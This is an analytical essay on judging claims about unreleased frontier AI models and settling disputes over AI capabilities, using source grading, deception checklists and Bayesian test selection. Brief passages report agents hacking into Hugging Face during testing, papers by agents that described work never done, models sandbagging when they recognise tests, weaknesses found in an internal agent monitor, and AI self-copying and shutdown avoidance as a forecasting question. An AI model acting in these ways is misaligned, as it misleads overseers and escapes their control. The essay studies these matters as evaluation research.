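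Mills's story makes several claims, and they deserve different numbers. The grades below are illustrative judgements.

| Claim | Source | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies have models stronger than their public ones | Anonymous insiders | F1 | Anthropic described Model 2, and both companies credit unreleased models with proofs that anyone can check |
| These models are hard to contain in tests | Anonymous insiders | F2 | OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during testing |
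| They are "far more powerful" | Anonymous insiders | F3 | Plausible, but nobody gives a measure |
| Model 2 is noticeably better than Mythos 5 | Anthropic | C2 | The company can test the model, but outsiders have found faults in its reports |
| Anthropic withheld Model 2 over safety concerns | OECD's AI-generated summary | F4 | Anthropic gave a different reason |
| Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold by July | METR | B2 | METR saw private evidence and has criticised Anthropic before |

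Mills knows who the insiders are and may be able to replace the F with a better grade, but readers cannot. Splitting the story into claims also shows that hardly anyone disputes the confirmed part, which is that stronger models exist.

### How consistently people use the grades

Analysts find it hard to grade the letter and the number independently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite older research in which people mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and let the source's reliability influence their view of the claim. In a 1975 study, American army captains used graded reports to judge which of two camps was more likely to face an attack, and separately gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, the probabilities either were tied or contradicted the captains' choice of camp.

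Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to rate differently graded information on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the analysts rated a claim graded E1 (confirmed, but from an unreliable source) as more likely to be accurate than one graded A5, but less trustworthy. Asking people whether they trust claims can therefore produce the opposite ranking from asking whether the claims are accurate.

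The analysts also answered some of the questions twice. An earlier study had found that people's two answers were closest when the letter and number agreed. Kelly and colleagues used a different formula to measure the gap between answers and found that analysts were least consistent on those grades, so the earlier result may have come from the formula that study used.

Many people have strong opinions about AI companies, which increases the risk that their grade for a source will influence their grade for its claim. Someone who distrusts Anthropic might give the Riemann proof a D4, but the claim deserves a 1 whoever released it, because proof-checking programs have confirmed the proof. A simple precaution is to have one person grade the sources and another grade the claims without knowing who made them.

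### Who might be misleading whom

Heuer and Pherson's handbook also has a checklist for detecting deception. The analyst checks whether someone has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, whether they have done it before, whether they control what the source sees or reports, and whether the evidence fits what other sources say.

OpenAI and Anthropic have motives both to exaggerate and to play down what their models can do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to impress investors before going public while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. A large lead appeals to investors but may alarm regulators and spur on rivals. Both companies have also warned policymakers about open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to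 gain if those models face more scrutiny. This gives the two companies a reason to make powerful AI in general sound dangerous.

Staff have mixed motives too. Some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, so they may want the models to sound alarming. But they probably risked their jobs by talking, which suggests they believed what they said. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments. But METR does accept free access, and it needs companies to keep granting it.

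Every AI company has the opportunity to mislead people about its unreleased models, because outsiders cannot run them. A proof leaves much less room for deception, because anyone can check it without trusting the company. But as Tao pointed out, a proof does not reveal failed attempts or help from experts.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and explained that it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report stated that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public wording matched the central estimate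 but left out this uncertainty, which made a speedup below 2 sound more certain than Anthropic believed it was.

Sometimes readers get an evaluator's findings only through the company that made the model. Anthropic wrote that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with its own assessment, but METR's list of published evaluations has no entry for that model. METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did in May when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's own conclusion. But METR also warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

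Models may also behave differently when they can tell a test from real use, so a low score shows only the least a model can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks for this with GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

### What became of earlier claims

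Past practice is easier to judge from a record. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, The Blaze recalled that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about GPT-2 in 2019. Later claims about unreleased models include Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's warning about Astra, reported in August in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

| Claim about a model before general release | Date | What happened later |
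|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-2 is too risky to release because it could mass-produce propaganda | 2019 | OpenAI released it in full that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is a "striking leap" on many benchmarks | April 2026 | Outside tests confirmed a leap in exploiting software flaws, but not clearly in finding them |
| OpenAI: an internal model has disproved the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | The disproof stands |
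| OpenAI: Astra may have critical hacking ability | August 2026 | OpenAI said in September that it did; outside tests showed that it led in mathematics but not in software |
| Anthropic: Model 2 is noticeably better than Mythos 5 | August 2026 | Anthropic had no plans to release it, so outsiders cannot easily check |

The companies have been fairly reliable about what their models can do, but less reliable about the harm that would follow. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but the feared wave of propaganda did not arrive when OpenAI released it. The Astra entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI assigned the hacking rating itself both times. The list is also biased, since companies seldom announce that an internal model was disappointing.

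Most of the claims that held up were about a specific ability or result that somebody could check. "Far more powerful" is about neither, so the record supports it only a little. Earlier warnings from staff are no better as a guide, because they were mainly about safety and didn't estimate the gap in a way that later releases could confirm. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported a round of these warnings in February, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an anonymous source in August on researchers' "real concern" after the Hugging Face incident.

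### How large is the lead?

The two companies may have different leads, so it is better to ask about one of them. How far ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's best unreleased model on 24 November 2026? There are three hypotheses:

- The lead is small, at less than six months of progress in every field.
- The lead is uneven, at six months or more in some fields, such as mathematics, but not in most.
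- The lead is large, at six months or more in most fields.

The likelihoods below are illustrative judgements, each made assuming the evidence to its left is already known.

| Lead | An unreleased Claude model helps prove the Riemann hypothesis | Insiders say "far more powerful" | Model 2 was a smaller step than Mythos | Probability, from equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 14 per cent |
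| Uneven | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 43 per cent |
| Large | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 43 per cent |

The proof is the best evidence against a small lead, but it would be stronger evidence if someone had given Fable 5.2 the same problem, budget and expert help. The proof concerns only mathematics, so it cannot show whether the lead is uneven or large. Model 2 is weak evidence about November because it already existed in July, and Anthropic may have built better models since then.

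Equal starting odds probably overstate the chance of a large lead, because companies have usually released their best models within months. OpenAI, for example, delayed Astra but announced its coming release within a month. Starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would become 25, 45 and 30 per cent, making an uneven lead the most likely, but not by much.

Counting repeats of the same report as separate evidence distorts the estimate more than a poor choice of starting odds does. If someone treated Axios, TMZ and Raw Story as three independent reports, they would apply the second column three times. With equal starting odds, the probability of a large lead would rise from 43 to 66 per cent without any new evidence.

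A lead on benchmarks may also mean less in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times those Google measured. This is a good reason to include messy work in any test of the gap between unreleased and public models, but it does not show whether that gap is large, because Naam does not compare the two.

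### Access and later release

Outside evaluators have often tested models shortly before release, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Those tests provide little evidence about models a company keeps for itself. Companies sometimes give outsiders more access. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new weaknesses.

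An evaluator could use similar access to measure the lead directly. It would choose 100 new tasks each in mathematics, software and office work, and run Anthropic's best unreleased and public models on them with the same scaffold and budget. The three hypotheses predict different results:

- If the lead is small, the public model should come close in all three fields.
- If it is uneven, the unreleased model should be far ahead in one field, probably mathematics, and close in the others.
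- If it is large, the unreleased model should be far ahead in at least two.

With 100 tasks in a field, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 7 percentage points, by the same formula as for the test of open models. On tests where the best score rises 5 points a month, a six-month lead would be 30 points, which the test would easily detect. The evaluator could publish only the three differences. Rivals could learn something from them about Anthropic's position, but much less about how it trains its models.

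An easier way to check the size of the lead is to test later public models. The company could give an evaluator the unreleased model's scores and a frozen copy of the tasks now, and the evaluator could run each new public model on those tasks. If the lead was small in November and progress continues at the same pace, a public model should match those scores by late May 2027. The company would also have to keep the original version of the unreleased model, because it may change the model before releasing it. Such a change is why the two versions of Mythos Preview caused confusion. This check works only if companies keep releasing their best models. If they reserve them for internal use, as some people told Mills they might, public models could take longer to catch up even if the lead in November was small.

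## A procedure for disputes about what AI can do now

Two tests from autumn 2026 support opposite conclusions about whether AI agents can do scientific research. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports that two agents beat experts' solutions on 86 and 81 per cent of 100 research problems. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports that nine agents wrote 135 papers continuing scientists' unpublished work, and that none met all the scientists' conditions. A believer and a sceptic can each cite one of these results, so another score would probably not end the argument.

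The procedure below adapts the intelligence techniques to disputes about what AI can do now. It drops the tally of minuses from analysis of competing hypotheses and adds methods from forecasting. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some steps have better evidence than others.

1. State the claim in full, with the model version, setup, budget, tasks, comparison, threshold and date.
2. Settle the definitions before arguing about the facts.
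3. List possible explanations separately, then combine the lists.
4. Before seeing a result, write down how likely it would be under each explanation.
5. Choose the test that should bring the two sides closest together for its cost.
6. Average the independent judgements.
7. Score everyone's predictions once the answer comes in.

### Stating the claim

REE gives an agent a working solution and up to 12 hours to improve it, then compares the result with an established expert solution. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol surpassed the expert solutions within two hours, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. In Welleck's test, an agent must turn a suggested direction into a full paper. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Both results can be true, since an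 agent may be good at improving something a program can measure and bad at writing an honest paper.

A fuller claim might read: "As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 can answer the main questions of 20 unpublished machine-learning papers well enough that expert reviewers accept its papers at least half as often as human-written ones. It does this in Anthropic's coding agent, with six days and $3,000 per question." REE could not confirm that claim, and Welleck's test could not refute it.

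People who disagree about what an AI has achieved often judge it against different standards without saying so. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the reaction when Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent engineer would have produced.

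Costs need the same care. In Kapoor and colleagues' own test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost $25. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Step 2 is needed because people seldom notice they are using different definitions. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, compared with 9 per cent of their factual ones. Agreeing on definitions will not end every dispute, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about when AI will match people at most valuable work. Colleagues with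 similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Explanations and likelihoods

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test research ability directly. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for each of two papers. The papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget.

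At least four explanations fit this failure. The model may lack research judgement, the scaffold may have limited it, six days may have been too short, or the reviewers may have been harsh because they knew an AI had written the papers. The team's members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed too early to one idea. In step 3, people write their lists alone because group brainstorming usually produces fewer ideas.

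Kirgis and colleagues report that the team surveyed 12 collaborators before the main runs, and that two-thirds said the limits of the scaffold might explain a failure. A failure is then weaker evidence against the model, and how much weaker depends on how often a capable model would fail in this scaffold. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that the model can do such research, and thinks a model without the ability would fail 98 per cent of the time. If a capable model would fail only 10 per cent of the time, the failure should lower their confidence to 29 per cent. If a capable model would fail half the time, their confidence should fall only to 67 per cent. Someone who chooses between those failure rates after seeing the result can justify keeping almost any opinion, so step 4 is to state the rate in advance.

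The team tested the scaffold explanation by giving one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model failed in similar ways, so a fault in one scaffold is unlikely to explain the failures. The team did not test whether the reviewers were biased. It could do so by giving other experts a mix of the agents' papers and human papers on similar questions, without saying which were which.

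### Choosing a test

An indicator only has to favour one hypothesis over another, whereas a crux has to change the minds of people on opposing sides. In both cases, people need a clear way to tell whether it has happened. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But someone has to measure that share, and Anthropic's estimate for its own research relies on ratings by its own models.

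In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measure how useful a question is in two ways. Its value of information is how much the answer should change one person's belief, and its value of discrimination is how much the answer should change the gap between two people's beliefs. They call a question a convergent crux if the answer should narrow the gap, and a divergent crux if it should widen it.

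Suppose one side thinks a claim 80 per cent likely and the other thinks it 30 per cent likely. They agree that a test would come out positive with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the believer's probability after a positive result would be

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 ÷ 0.76,

or about 95 per cent. The sceptic's would be 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 66 per cent. A negative result would take them to about 33 and 5 per cent. The gap of 50 points therefore shrinks to under 30 either way.

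A second positive result from an equally good, independent test would raise the two sides' estimates to 99 and 90 per cent. If the second result were negative, their estimates would be 69 and 19 per cent, as far apart as when they started.

The next table compares that test with two others, using illustrative probabilities. Many models pass the easy benchmark without having the ability. The hard demonstration is a single attempt at a spectacular task that even a capable model would usually fail.

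| Test | Chance of a positive result if the claim is true | If it is false | Gap after a positive result | Gap after a negative result | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 29 points | 28 points | 29 points |
| Easy benchmark | 0.9 | 0.7 | 48 points | 45 points | 48 points |
| Hard demonstration | 0.3 | 0.01 | 6 points | 51 points | 43 points |

A successful demonstration would nearly end the dispute, but the believer gives it only a 24 per cent chance and the sceptic 10 per cent. The last column weights the two outcomes by the average of the two sides' predictions. There is a shorter way to calculate it:

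expected gap = present gap − ½ × (q₁ − q₂) × (s₁ + s₂).

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the believer and the sceptic give to a positive result, and s₁ and s₂ are how much higher each one's belief would be after a positive result than after a negative one. The formula assumes that the believer stays the more confident of the two. For the fair test, the believer gives a positive result a probability of 0.76 and the sceptic gives it 0.41, and each one's belief would be about 61 points higher after a positive result than after a negative one. The expected reduction is ½ × 0.35 × 1.22, or about 21 points.

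If both sides give a result the same probability, q₁ − q₂ is zero and they should not expect the test to bring them closer. The quickest way to screen proposed tests is therefore to ask each side to predict the results and discard any test where the predictions match.

### When the sides disagree about the test

Now suppose the sceptic thinks developers have tuned their models to the fair test, so that a model without the ability would still pass with probability 0.7. The believer still puts that probability at 0.2. A positive result raises the believer's estimate to 95 per cent but the sceptic's only to 36, so the gap widens from 50 points to 59. A negative result narrows it to 21 points. Both sides now give a positive result a probability of 0.76, so the expected gap after the test is still 50 points.

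The two sides should settle how good the test is before running it on the disputed model. They could try it on ten models that both agree lack the ability. If two of the ten pass, that result is about 200 times as likely under the believer's figure of 0.2 as under the sceptic's 0.7. The true ratio would be smaller if some of the models share training data, and older models may be less tuned to the test than the disputed one. Fort ran a check of this kind on repaired FreeBSD code.

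A test also needs cases that ought to pass. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers read the agents' drafts over many rounds, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Because the reviewers saw only bad papers, we can't tell whether they were exercising good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may reject everything. Including a few strong papers written by humans would have shown whether they do.

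### Combining and scoring the judgements

An outsider who needs a single number can average the judgements of about three people who have seen different evidence, because adding more analysts helped little in the British trial. Anyone who publishes the average should also publish both sides' figures, because an average of 55 per cent could mean that everyone is unsure or that one side says 80 and the other 30.

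The survey before the shadow evaluations shows what a scored record might look like. The median collaborator gave a 30 per cent chance that the reviewers would at least weakly accept the work, and a 60 per cent chance that it would include something of interest to them. Only the second happened, so the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16 respectively. The collaborators did worse on engineering, where nine of 11 wrongly expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

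We can learn almost nothing about anyone's skill from two scored probabilities. But Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field, and questions about what AI can do now can help supply them because they resolve within days or weeks.

### How joint attempts have gone

The most thorough search for cruxes about AI concerned the distant future. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI would cause human extinction or permanent collapse by 2100. The 11 worried participants were experts in the field. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

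Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. In some cases, even this small movement had little to do with debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many commonly debated AI abilities was a weak crux. Settling what models can do now may therefore do little to resolve the argument about extinction. It could still do a lot to resolve narrower disputes, where the test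 bears directly on the claim.

METR and the institute ran a pilot in 2025 that used conditional forecasts, which ask how likely an event would be if something else happened first. Eight experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for a two-year period before 2029. The median was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent. They would have learned little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

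The month-long projects are a good crux only if the groups also disagree about how likely AI is to succeed at them. A positive result would cut the gap between their forecasts from 12 points to 2.5, but a negative result could widen it. Suppose both groups gave a positive result a 30 per cent chance. To be consistent with their overall forecasts, they would have to end at about 19.8 and 3.7 per cent after a negative result, a gap of 16 points. The expected gap would then still be 12 points. This calculation treats each group's median as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.

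The two groups still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect society, even when they assumed it had happened. METR also saw signs that participants had interpreted some questions differently, despite careful work on the definitions.

The shadow evaluations tested what AI can do now, but people on opposing sides of the debate did not design them together. In AI as Normal Technology's post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the team's leaders acknowledge that they are known for one position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators with other views and want adversarial collaborators in the core team next time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also gives an early answer of "no", based on a separate test by Epoch AI. No team drawn equally from both camps seems to have designed and run a test of what AI can do now.

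Opponents have done this in other fields. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025), subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question", reports two studies with 6,181 participants in total. The studies tested three rival hypotheses about whether political views affect how readily people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

That kind of outcome is common. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that beliefs had shifted, a quarter said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side. Even so, 27 said they would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances. All the projects had been published or were close to publication, so the sample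 probably leaves out people with worse experiences.

### Objections to the procedure

This procedure takes time and money. The extinction project used roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, if the medians are typical, and the shadow evaluation team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. But the first four steps need only a few hours, and they may show that the sides never disagreed about the facts. The expected gap also helps in choosing which test to fund. In the illustration, the fair test should close about nine times as much of the gap as the easy benchmark, so it is better value unless it costs more than nine times as much. AI may also reduce the labour. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help opposing psychologists work together.

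Critics can also rightly object that the numbers are falsely precise, since nobody can tell a belief of 80 per cent from one of 75. The remedy is to check whether other figures would change the choice of test. If the fair test's false-positive rate were anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, rather than 0.2, the gap after the test would be between 18 and 36 points, still well below the easy benchmark's 45 to 48. Replacing the numbers with words would only hide the uncertainty, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility".

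Results go out of date quickly. The shadow evaluations, published in July 2026, used models that their developers have since replaced, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Successes stay relevant longer than failures, because a newer model can usually do what an older one did. Claude Fable 5 is one exception, because Anthropic deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Teams can also design repeatable tests. Repeating a shadow evaluation takes only a new unpublished paper and willing authors, and the predictions people made about the old models still count towards their track records.

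The hardest problem is that people may choose hypotheses and tests that suit them. Isch and colleagues' participants recommend a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, written predictions, and a public analysis plan before anyone collects data. One arbiter analysed the results without knowing which condition was which. In a dispute about AI, each side could also choose half the tasks and state in advance which result would count against its position. Everyone should reserve some probability, perhaps 10 per cent, for an explanation that nobody has listed. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, slips were initially an unlisted explanation.

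*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that the search for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can end in one that is peripheral to all of them. AI disputants can guard against this by asking how much each possible result would change each side's view, since a peripheral test would barely change anyone's. Disputants cannot force people to take part, and those who suspect they are wrong have the most reason to refuse. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting less prominent supporters of the same view, who have less to lose.
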